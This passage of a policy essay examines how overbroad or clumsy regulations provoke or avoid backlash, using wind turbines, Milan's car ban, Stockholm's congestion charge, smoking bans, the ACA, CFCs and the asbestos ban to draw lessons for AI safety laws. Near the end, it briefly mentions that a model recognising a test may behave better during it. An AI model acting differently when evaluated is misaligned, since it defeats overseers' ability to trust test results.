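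Stokes (2015) used this as a natural experiment in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*. Developers went where the wind was strongest, and residents could neither attract nor stop them, so a precinct's politics should have had little to do with whether it got a turbine. She compared 6,186 precincts, averaging 350 voters each, across the 2003, 2007 and 2011 elections. By 2011, 184 of them had a proposed turbine and 52 had a working one. The Liberals' vote share fell by about 4 percentage points in precincts with a proposed turbine and 10 in those with a working one, relative to precincts with neither. She got similar results when she used wind strength to predict where the turbines would go.

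The effect reached about three kilometres from a turbine. In national elections, the same voters hardly punished the national Liberal Party because they knew it had no control over the policy.

In a 2010 poll of the province, 90% of respondents still supported wind power in their region. But more than fifty groups formed to oppose the turbines, and both rival parties promised to end the subsidy. In 2011 the Liberals lost their majority by one seat, and afterwards they effectively halted new wind projects.

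Stokes estimates that the party lost 6,050 votes because of the turbines. That is an average of about 230 in each of the 26 districts she studied, enough to decide only a very close race. Journalists attributed the party's lost majority to rural anger over the turbines, and politicians' belief in that explanation may have mattered more than its accuracy. Opponents of AI regulation could benefit from the same kind of inference, since a legislator who sees a colleague lose after sponsoring an AI bill will not wait for a statistical analysis before blaming the bill.

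Wind turbines do not always lose a party votes, and in the United States Democrats appear to have gained votes in districts where developers built them. Most AI rules also do not burden local residents the way a turbine can. A reporting duty for frontier developers burdens a few offices in San Francisco, whose employees are too few to swing an election, so opponents of such a rule have to rely on money and persuasion instead of their own votes.

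### Banned cars in Milan

In July 2018 the centre-left mayor of Milan announced Area B, a zone covering 72% of the city's territory that would be closed to the most polluting cars on weekdays. Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a resident's median annual income. Lega, a right-wing populist party, became the ban's most vocal opponent.

Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners about their cars, votes and views. The city banned diesel cars built to the Euro 4 emissions standard but not petrol cars of the same standard, nor any cars built to the newer Euro 5 standard. To isolate the effect of the ban, the researchers compared the share of each group that voted for Lega in the European elections of May 2019:

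effect = (diesel Euro 4 − petrol Euro 4) − (diesel Euro 5 − petrol Euro 5)

The first difference combines the effect of the ban with any general difference between diesel and petrol drivers. Subtracting the second, which includes only the general difference, leaves the effect of the ban. By this estimate, the ban raised the Lega vote among owners of the banned cars by 13.5 percentage points, in a sample where 24.4% voted for Lega overall. Before the announcement, these owners had not been moving towards Lega any faster than the others.

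These owners were reacting to a loss they had not yet fully suffered, since the ban on diesel Euro 4 cars took effect in October 2019, five months after the election. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only 293 respondents owned one of these cars, and they were recalling in January 2021 how they had voted almost two years earlier.

The ban did not turn owners of banned cars against environmental protection. They were as likely as others to support climate goals, and more likely to express interest in donating to a local group that campaigns against smog. They were also 36 percentage points more likely to say that protecting the environment was a job for governments and big firms more than for citizens. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of solution aversion, because these owners had lost money to a remedy they disliked and still believed in the problem. The same may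 not hold for AI, because people in Milan can see and smell the pollution, while most of the danger from AI is still a forecast.

Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to vote for Lega than owners whose cars were never banned. This suggests that compensation may reduce backlash, but the evidence for that is weaker. Colantone and colleagues did not know whether people had received the money before they voted, and applicants may have differed from non-applicants. Stokes similarly suggests that governments could share revenue from wind projects with the communities that host them.

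An AI law could follow the same principle by funding the tests it requires of small developers or by exempting those developers. Compensating the largest developers would look absurd, and they fear delay, liability and stricter rules later as well as the expense.

The mayor's own Democratic Party did not measurably lose votes among the owners of banned cars. Most of those who switched to Lega came from small parties and other right-wing or populist parties. The study shows how people who lose from a policy react, but an advocate also needs to know how those who benefit react. It could not rule out that the Democratic Party gained votes among people who enjoyed the cleaner air.

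### When the public has had enough

Support for further rules can also fall because people have got what they wanted. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied preferences for government spending and found that people ask for less of an increase after spending goes up, and for more after it goes down. *Degrees of Democracy* extends the idea to policy in general. In its simplest form:

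demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose the public's preferred strictness for AI rules is 60 on a scale of 100, and current law stands at 20, so the demand for stricter rules is 40. A new law that raises strictness to 50 reduces that demand to 10. If an overbroad law instead raises strictness to 75, demand falls to minus 15, and people tell pollsters that regulation has gone too far, even though they still want 60. If the legislature repealed that law, demand would return to 40.

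In a backlash, the level of regulation people prefer itself falls. If living under the overbroad law convinces them that 40 is strict enough, repeal restores only half of the old demand. Polls usually ask whether there should be more regulation or less, and that question cannot distinguish the two cases. A pollster would have to ask which rules people want, or ask again after a repeal.

The distinction matters most for a badly aimed rule. If people judge a rule's strictness by headlines and paperwork, one that does nothing about the danger can satisfy their demand for regulation as fully as one that works. They might then lose interest in a better law because they think they already have a good one. There would be no anger or opposition movement to warn advocates that this had happened.

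Most voters probably don't follow AI law closely enough for this. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021), people often take their cue from which party is in power when an issue divides the parties. That would fit Pew's finding that Democrats became more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI once a Republican was president. Navigator's measure of support for more regulation also rose during 2026, even though states were adding laws. Either few people noticed those laws, or the amount of regulation the public wanted was rising faster than the amount in law.

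### Who leads a backlash

Some political scientists doubt that public backlash happens at all. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, define opinion backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift against a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo. They looked for such a shift on gay rights, where many commentators assumed that court victories would turn the public against the winners.

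In their experiment, people read one of four invented news stories. One said a court had legalised gay rights in Oregon, another said the legislature had done so, and a third reported a gay pride parade. The fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. The researchers then asked how warmly people felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them. They also studied the effect of two real Supreme Court rulings in June 2013. According to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*, they surveyed more than 2,400 people earlier that month and a new sample in the days after the rulings.

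Neither test showed a backlash, even among groups inclined to dislike gay people. Interviews held a few days after a ruling cannot detect a slow change, though other survey data showed no sign of one either. The larger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that a licensing rule would take up its opponents' time and money, as the ban in Milan did, while a same-sex wedding places no burden on the neighbours.

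Bishin and his colleagues later argued in *Elite Mobilization* (2019) that many people had seen a backlash where opinion had not moved because leaders of existing organisations use a new policy to raise money and rouse people who already agree with them. They tested this on Iowa, which newspapers had treated as a classic backlash. The state's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, when only about 27% of the public favoured it. The following year voters removed three of the judges, the first Iowa justices to lose such a vote in the 48 years the state had held them.

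The campaign against the judges received $990,851 in six contributions, and only about 18% of the money came from Iowa. In comparable contests elsewhere, almost 62% came from inside the state. A revolt by ordinary Iowans would probably have drawn many small donations from within the state. The campaign also began sixteen months after the ruling. Its organisers recruited pastors and reminded sympathetic voters to turn over the ballot paper, because the question about the judges was on the back.

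Donors from other states could not vote in Iowa, however, and would have achieved little if Iowans had liked the ruling. *Elite Mobilization* also acknowledges older studies in which support for legal gay relationships fell after Supreme Court decisions. The elite account explains when a reaction starts and how large it becomes better than it explains why some causes have so many people ready to respond.

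Which account is right matters to advocates. If a clumsy rule turned the public against AI regulation, every later bill would be harder to pass, perhaps for years. If it mainly gave organised opponents something to campaign on, advocates could bargain with them, divide them or outspend them.

### The money came before the laws

The AI industry's main political organisation appeared before any American state had enacted a law on frontier models. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025. California passed its frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. Leading the Future had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put tens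 of millions of dollars into its own super PACs.

The backers were responding to the threat of rules, since both bills were public and many opponents had already rallied against SB 1047 before its veto. They also had a model in Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections and gained a reputation for ending the careers of candidates it opposed.

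This was elite mobilisation by the test that Bishin and his colleagues applied to Iowa, since a few very large donors spent far from home. But the test works less well here, because the Iowa donors had nothing to lose from same-sex marriage there, whereas an AI company that funds a super PAC may itself have to comply with the law. Patashnik's theory would predict such opposition from any group that faces a concentrated cost and has the means to fight it. The money on the other side was just as concentrated. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

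The two networks opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had chosen Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. In *The Flood*, Leicht puts spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Leicht doubts that Bores lost because he sponsored a safety law, a conclusion similar to the one Ontario's journalists drew when they blamed turbines for the Liberals' lost majority. Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start, and the fight over AI money also made Bores much better known. Leicht thinks the greater harm was that everyone else became less willing to get involved. He writes that congressional leaders are encouraging members to take no position on AI, because races that attract AI money tend to become races about AI.

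Better drafting would probably not have protected Bores. Salib considers his RAISE Act one of the better AI bills, and Bores still became the industry's first target. Companies that oppose binding rules in general have good reason to attack a careful one, because it is more likely to last. If so, advocates who weaken a bill to avoid a fight with these companies may face one anyway. They have more to gain from leaving the hospitals and universities out of a bill, since those institutions would not object to a narrow law.

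### The moratorium that united its opponents

Supporters of light regulation also provoked organised opposition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Like a bad safety rule, the moratorium was too broad. It threatened laws on child safety, fraud and musicians' voices as well as laws on frontier models, and it offered no federal standards in return. State attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

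Senators rejected the proposal almost unanimously, but for different reasons. Some wanted strict AI laws, some wanted to protect their own state's law, and others had supported a compromise until it collapsed the night before.

The industry's allies then looked for another route. SoRelle notes that the American system suits countermobilisation because groups can search among many institutions for a sympathetic one. After a second attempt in Congress failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but it can make them more expensive to enforce. This one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

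The moratorium's lasting effect may have been on its opponents. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published the draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. In exchange, according to Leicht, it would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier models and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, rejected the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety provisions.

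Leicht, who liked the draft, blames this partly on the alliance that had beaten the moratorium. It includes labour unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for a narrow frontier standard. The safety groups refused because they expected public concern to grow and a better offer to follow. Leicht concedes that the bill would probably have failed anyway. Still, the crude moratorium seems to have made a more careful version of the same idea harder to pass. Leicht fears the same effect for safety rules, though here it hurt the people who wanted fewer of them.

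### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an employee of Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts warning that AI could destroy humanity, which drew more than 170 million views. Within days, many other posts attacked the people and groups who give such warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 of these attacks from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine types. Some posts described effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, as a doomsday cult. Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", attacked the evaluation organisation METR, or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary.

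All nine lines spiked after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people connected with Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other industry-backed groups or the White House, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But Johnston, who sympathises with the safety groups, also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry. He selected accounts for their part in the campaign, so his data cannot measure the share of all criticism for which the industry was responsible. Shared arguments and timing also do not prove that anyone coordinated the posts, because thousands of people had just read the same viral warning.

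The trigger was a warning, followed by an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of frontier models. No new rule was involved, but past rules contributed indirectly, since fights over earlier bills had helped to create the organisations that spread the opposing arguments. Those arguments had also circulated for a long time. The public did not follow the organisations, at least at first. Johnston cites polling in which the importance people attached to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year, and most of Quinnipiac's respondents that autumn wanted independent safety standards. This pattern of loud, organised hostility without a matching change in opinion is close to what Bishin and his colleagues found on gay rights.

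The critics' arguments need answers, whoever paid to spread them. Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He says that if governments banned uncontrolled research, the public would know less about what AI can do and would lack the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He also questions whether AI will outperform people at every kind of task, and whether self-improving systems would run out of control.

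Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to who would enforce the rules. It describes a circle in which companies commission safety evaluations, evaluators publicise alarming results, donors pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. It names people who moved into AI from efforts to limit disinformation on social media, which it regards as censorship. Much of this is guilt by association, and one adviser's past views on Facebook are little evidence of whether a model is dangerous. But the conflict of interest is a fair concern. A group that defines a danger should not be the only judge of whether a company has dealt with it. A law could reduce the problem by letting several evaluators compete and having their methods published.

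In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the charge that companies invented the danger to sell products or shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or higher. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not rebut Petti's argument, because sincere people can still write a law that only the largest companies can afford to obey.

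A clumsy rule would help critics like Petti most. Leading the Future had its funding commitments before the first frontier law passed, so it did not need a bad law to raise that money. A writer who predicts that safety laws will crush independent research needs an example, and a state would supply one if it made a student get a licence to train a spam filter.

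## How a disputed rule can gain support after it takes effect

Opposition to a burdensome rule tends to peak just before it takes effect, when people know what they will have to give up but have seen none of the benefit. The owners of banned cars in Milan voted at about that point. If a rule stays in force through its first months, opinion can turn in its favour, which is an example of self-reinforcing feedback.

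Opponents of a rule have a reason to exaggerate its costs beforehand, and once it is in force people can check those claims. They may also notice benefits they had doubted. Firms that have paid to comply may oppose repeal because it would reward rivals that delayed. People who gain from the rule start to rely on it and will defend it. Eventually the behaviour it forbids may seem odd or rude. Familiarity alone is not enough, though. American drivers used the 1974 seat-belt device every day and never came to like it.

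### Paying to drive into Stockholm

Stockholm's congestion charge was politically tainted from the start. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls during the next term. The Social Democrats then needed the Green party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in return. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014), even many supporters of charging feared that a rushed, failed attempt would block the idea for years, much as Leicht fears for AI rules.

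During a trial from January to July 2006, drivers paid one or two euros each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday, up to six euros a day. Planners hoped to cut traffic across the boundary by 10% to 15%, and it fell by about 22%. Congestion fell by 30% to 50%. In spring 2004, 43% of residents with an opinion had said they would vote for permanent charges. That share dropped to 34% just before the trial and rose to 53% during it. In a referendum in September 2006, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charges. Support reached 65% in December 2007 and 72% in late 2013.

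Residents could see the benefit within weeks on streets they used every day. The city also published almost thirty reports on the trial's effects, and the share of newspaper articles with a positive angle rose from 3% in autumn 2005 to 42% in spring 2006. Because the trial ended before the referendum, voters could compare the streets with and without the charge. Drivers also adjusted easily. Researchers compared drivers' own accounts with traffic counts and found that drivers had not noticed about three quarters of the reduction in their trips.

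Personal experience of the road does not fully explain the change in support, because people without cars showed the same fall and recovery as drivers. Support among the drivers who paid most often rose from 15% to 53% by 2011, but the fall before the trial was steepest among people who did not expect to pay. Eliasson suggests that the campaign had become a moral argument about cars and broken promises, which put off people with no money at stake. The referendum then gave the charge democratic legitimacy, and a new centre-right government set the revenue aside for roads, which reassured motorists that the charge was not an attack on them. After that, no party proposed abolishing it. Eliasson finds little evidence that driving at rush hour became less socially acceptable, so changing norms probably did not cause the recovery.

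The scheme's exemption for cars that could run on alternative fuels was badly aimed, because it included ethanol cars whose owners filled them with petrol. The share of exempt cars rose from 3% to 15% in three years, and critics questioned whether the environment had gained anything. The government ended the exemption for newly sold cars in 2009 and for all cars in 2012, while support for the charge stayed high. Salib expects legislatures to make this kind of repair to imperfect AI laws.

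Edinburgh voted on its congestion charge before the charge had begun, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*. Nobody knows whether residents would have changed their minds after living with it. Eliasson cites a survey of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon in which only residents' experience of a charge could explain Stockholm's much higher support. Three cities are too few to prove that experience raises support, but the timing of the Stockholm polls also suggests that it does.

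### Smoking in Irish pubs

In 2004 Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs. Among smokers, support for a total ban in bars and pubs rose from 13% before the law to 46% afterwards, and support for a total ban in restaurants rose from 45% to 77%, according to Cancer Research UK's *Smoking ban gets strong backing from Irish smokers* (2006). The level of support measured before the ban depends heavily on the question asked. In a poll that the Irish Office for Tobacco Control commissioned before the ban, nearly 40% of smokers supported the proposed law.

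Bar workers had the most to gain from the smoking ban, since they breathed other people's smoke for whole shifts, but they could also lose their jobs if customers stayed at home. Pursell, Allwright and colleagues (2007), in *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions*, questioned 288 bar workers before the ban and 220 of the same people a year later. Support for the ban rose from 59.5% to 76.8% overall, and from 39.4% to 66.7% among smokers. The participants were volunteers from three areas, so these percentages may not hold for all bar workers.

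Customers could smell the difference on the first evening of Ireland's smoking ban. Few publicans defied the law. In the first six months, the authorities prosecuted only 11 of about 7,000 bars, and monthly calls to the compliance line fell from 1,524 to 145. The law also helped some of the people it restricted, as almost half of Irish smokers said it had made them more likely to quit.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that support for a complete indoor smoking ban at work kept growing for years after the law took effect. Among smokers, support rose from 41.5% before the law to 54.3% a year after it and 68.5% after five years. Among non-smokers, it rose from 52.9% to 73.4%. But over a longer period, more of the change might have happened without the law, as smoking went out of fashion.

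Results in other countries were less consistent. *Correlates of the support for smoke-free policies among smokers* found that smokers' support varied in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places*, a 2023 review of newer bans in places such as campuses and playgrounds, found twelve studies that measured opinion before and after a ban. Support rose in six and did not change significantly in the other six. Two recorded an initial drop that later reversed. Only one of the twelve had a comparison group. This evidence suggests that when a smoking ban does not increase support, it usually leaves opinion unchanged rather than provoking a lasting backlash.

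### The health law that its opponents tried to repeal

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 benefited people for years without becoming popular. It subsidised insurance, expanded the public programme for the poor and stopped insurers from turning away people who were already ill. Yet only 33% of Americans viewed it favourably in October 2013, when the government's new insurance website was failing. That was the lowest figure in the Kaiser Family Foundation's regular polls, according to AJMC's *As GOP Weighs Repeal, Poll Finds Growing Support for Obamacare*.

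Jacobs and Mettler's *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* argues that party loyalty and distrust of government can cancel out the effect of a policy's benefits on public support. In the early years of the Affordable Care Act, people who gained from the law often said it had improved their access to care but still judged it as their party did.

The Affordable Care Act became more popular when people faced losing it. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016 and prepared to repeal the law. Its favourability rose five points between December and February, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Poll finds ACA support climbs amid repeal talk* (2017). It reached 48%, the highest in more than sixty polls, and Kirzinger, Sugarman and Brodie (2017), in *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll*, attributed most of the change to independents. Favourability hit another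 record in June 2025, while Congress was considering cuts, according to BenefitsPRO's *KFF poll two thirds of Americans unfavorable towards GOP tax budget bill* (2025).

For *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022) surveyed 1,200 adults in 2010 and returned to them every two years until 2018. Support for the law was 0.44 points higher in 2018 on a nine-point scale, after accounting for each person's earlier opinion. It rose by at least another half point among people with incomes under $35,000, and party loyalty predicted opinion somewhat less strongly than before. Mettler and colleagues suggest that the threat to the law made people notice benefits they had taken for granted, and that voters' resentment of losses now led them to support it.

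Their only measure of the threat is the year 2018, so it includes everything else that had changed since 2016. Opinions on immigration and Social Security did not shift in the same way, which makes a general change of mood a less likely explanation. Congress also cancelled the penalty for going without insurance, which might have made the law more popular by making it milder, but it did so only in December 2017, ten months after the record poll.

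Threats to a law do not always increase support for it. Favourability of the Affordable Care Act fell in January 2026, mainly among Republicans, during a debate over expiring subsidies, according to KFF's *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026). By March it was back at 61%, with 90% of Democrats in favour but only 32% of Republicans. Greater support also does not mean that people know what a law does. In KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024), two thirds of adults thought it very important that insurers could not refuse people because of their medical history. Only 39% knew that this protection came from the Act, compared with about 70% in 2010.

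### From spray cans to a treaty

A rule can become popular without making a stricter one easier to pass. Some AI safety advocates support weak rules partly because they hope strong ones will follow. The regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looks like a precedent. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

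Critics could argue that the first CFC rule came too early. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that CFC use in spray cans would probably have to fall eventually, but that waiting two years for better information would do no serious harm. Federal agencies began announcing plans for a ban within a month, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*. In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies banned CFCs as propellants, with some exceptions. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve production of certain CFCs by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

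The nine years between the ban and the treaty suggest that the ban did not lead naturally to the treaty. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978), the agency expected to decide the following year whether refrigerators and air conditioners needed controls too. Instead it seemed to wait and see, as Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* puts it, while forecasts of ozone loss rose and fell and industry lobbied a new president, Ronald Reagan, who was hostile to environmental rules. World production of CFCs began to grow again.

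*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the treaty to the discovery of the ozone hole, the threat of new domestic rules and the commercial interests of DuPont, the largest CFC producer. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits would create a market for more expensive substitutes. Public pressure seems to have mattered less. Several months after the United States signed, fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about ozone, according to Dialogue Earth.

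The ban on CFCs in spray cans probably helped by showing that industry could cope. In 1977 the EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, though consumers might save almost as much, according to a notice from the CPSC, the federal consumer safety agency. Mouzoon and Lincoln (2011), in *American Innovation*, a chapter from the advocacy group Public Citizen, report that manufacturers adapted and avoided the disaster they had predicted. But the ban may also have reduced the pressure for further restrictions, since it removed the best-known use of CFCs.

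Psychologists have studied a similar sequence in individuals. In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone asks for a small favour, such as a signature, and later for a bigger one, such as a donation. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and co-authors found mixed evidence, with the small request making people less likely to agree to the large one in some experiments. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one at 0.17 under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked agree to the large request, that correlation means that 58.5% of those who received the small request first agree, compared with 41.5% of those who did not.

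That difference would be useful to a charity, but it is weak evidence about legislation. The technique worked only for causes that benefit other people, and its success depended on whether people received an incentive for granting the first favour. A company that obeys a law to avoid a fine is not granting a favour, and the legislators who vote on a second AI law may not be the ones who voted on the first.

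### When a mild measure replaces a strong one

A mild measure can reduce support for a strong one. In a 2019 online experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Among those who could only accept or reject a carbon tax, 70% accepted it. Among those who could also choose a rule enrolling electricity customers in renewable energy unless they opted out, only 55% chose the tax, alone or with the other measure.

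In a larger experiment, where the tax's effect on prices was stressed, support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when the renewable-energy rule was available. When the alternative was a similar rule about pensions, support stayed at 44%, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy. Their support for the tax was 76% if they considered it first and 59% if they considered the renewable-energy rule first.

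Participants generally thought the mild rule was at least as effective as the tax, although it would do much less to cut emissions. Correcting that belief removed the effect. In the last experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when they considered it first, and 60% did when they considered the mild rule first. Support was 72% among people who considered the mild rule first but learned how little it would achieve, and 73% among those who learned that revenue from the tax could lower other taxes. Support for the mild rule hardly changed.

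These were five-minute surveys about hypothetical choices. They tested policies offered together and did not measure public opinion years after a policy was adopted. If the result carries over to AI, the risk comes mainly from a weak or badly aimed rule that people believe is effective. A disclosure law could reduce support for mandatory testing if its sponsors present it as the answer to catastrophic risk. They could avoid this by saying plainly what the law does not address, but politicians rarely do that when they enact a law. An overbroad licence requirement is less likely to have this effect, because people would not see it as a painless solution.

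### What an AI safety rule has to show for itself

Stockholm's charge recovered from a broken promise because it reduced traffic. A badly aimed AI rule would have no such success to point to, so time is more likely to repair political taint than bad aim. Even a well-aimed rule against catastrophes has difficulty here because, as with the millennium bug, success leaves nothing to see. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year without a law and 0.5% with an effective one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then:

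without an effective law: 0.99^10 = 90.4%

with an effective law: 0.995^10 = 95.1%

Someone who initially sees a 50% chance that the law is effective should raise that estimate only to 51% after ten years without an incident. Drivers in Stockholm got stronger evidence about the city's congestion charge within two weeks.

An AI rule is most likely to gain support after it takes effect by costing less than people expected. Most frontier companies already publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring them adds little expense, and predictions of ruin should soon prove wrong. Few people outside the industry will notice, but legislators might. An overbroad rule could instead prove its opponents right, for example by making a hospital wait three months for a licence to train a harmless model.

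Companies that have hired compliance staff and built testing systems may come to defend the rule, especially if it also binds their competitors. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows how useful industry support can be. In AI, such support would also strengthen the suspicion that large companies want regulation in order to shut out small ones.

Other defenders of a frontier AI rule are harder to identify. Repealing the health law would have taken insurance away from particular people, but nobody would lose anything so tangible if a state dropped a testing requirement. The moratorium proposed in 2025 prompted people to defend state AI laws, but many of them were concerned with laws other than frontier AI rules.

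Published test results and incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose a law requires outside testing before release, the testers find that a model gives usable help with a poison, and the company fixes the fault. If the regulator publishes an account without the dangerous details, voters can see a specific danger that the rule removed. But there may be no incident to report for years, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and people may take a published incident as proof that the rule has failed.

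Stockholm had traffic counts from before the congestion charge began. An AI regulator would need a similar baseline, because without one, a rise in reported faults after a law takes effect could mean that models had become more dangerous or only that companies had started looking for them.

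## What follows when an overbroad rule is struck down or cut back

Stockholm's congestion charge became popular because it stayed in force long enough for residents to notice the emptier streets. Many disputed rules don't last that long because a court strikes them down or a legislature repeals them, which can harm the regulator beyond the loss of the rule itself.

When judges strike down a rule, they explain what the law requires, and the regulator has to meet that requirement in later rules under the same law. Suppose a state agency requires a licence for every training run, and a court rejects the scheme because the agency never showed that a milder measure would fail. If the agency later wants to license only the three companies with frontier models, it has to show that a milder measure would fail for them. A court might never have asked for that proof if the agency had started with the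 narrower rule. Legislators can go further and forbid a whole class of measures, including mild ones that had caused little trouble. Officials may also stop using a power they still hold because they have watched years of work fail in court.

Asbestos, seat belts and saccharin are among the best-known American cases of an overbroad rule being struck down or cut back. They show how a regulator loses power, and whether people stop believing in the danger at the same time. They are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often overbroad rules fail like this.

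### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the EPA to restrict or ban a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk", but required the agency to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. Officials treated asbestos as the test case. By the 1960s scientists widely agreed that it caused cancer and lung disease. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a history based partly on the agency's archives, reports that even the White House budget officials who tried to block a ban did not seriously dispute this.

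In 1989, ten years after starting work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The average was a few million dollars per life, but the cost varied enormously between products. The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the ruling in which a federal appeals court reviewed the ban, set out some of the agency's estimates:

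| Banned product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| All products | 148–202 | $450–800 million | about $2–5 million |

Pipe accounted for more than a quarter of the ban's total cost and about 2% of the lives it would save. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of those lives, at a much lower cost per life.

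The judges struck down most of the ban. They objected that the EPA had compared it only with taking no further action, and had never estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The agency had counted benefits for only thirteen years, then relied on uncounted later ones to justify the expense. It had also declined to assess the substitutes properly. The EPA admitted that making iron or plastic pipe might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe, and engineers it had hired could not say whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe.

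Those faults were confined to one rule, and the EPA could have corrected them. But the judges also wrote that a ban could not stand if any other regulation would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. E. Donald Elliott, the agency's general counsel at the time, later called this an impossible burden. Opponents can always propose another alternative, and the agency would have to rule out every one.

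A narrower ban would probably have survived. The judges praised the EPA's work on brakes and found it reasonable to ban asbestos in the brakes of new cars, since manufacturers had already switched to substitutes in nearly all new disc brakes. They indicated they might have upheld that part if the agency had first considered milder measures. But a ban limited to new cars would have achieved less, because manufacturers were already giving up asbestos in them.

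Rothschild thinks the EPA could have justified the whole ban. Its staff refused on principle to put a dollar value on a life, so they compared a large dollar cost with a small number of deaths. She calculates that valuing the 202 deaths would have produced benefits of about $330 million against costs of about $450 million, and that counting deaths the agency had left out would have raised the benefits above the costs. Her argument about the total is persuasive, but the court reviewed the ban product by product, so a favorable total would not necessarily have saved the ban on pipe.

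The EPA did not reissue the ban, and it did not try to ban another chemical already in use until Congress changed the law in 2016. Rothschild argues that the ruling did not force this retreat. Elliott believed the judges really wanted evidence that the agency had considered milder options and had reasons for rejecting them. But the staff were demoralised, and the head of the toxic substances office doubted that anyone would agree to work on another such rule. Some political appointees were unenthusiastic about the ban, and companies were abandoning asbestos faster than the agency could write rules. Officials then told Congress and the public that the law had made a ban impossible, which meant they did not have to explain these other reasons.

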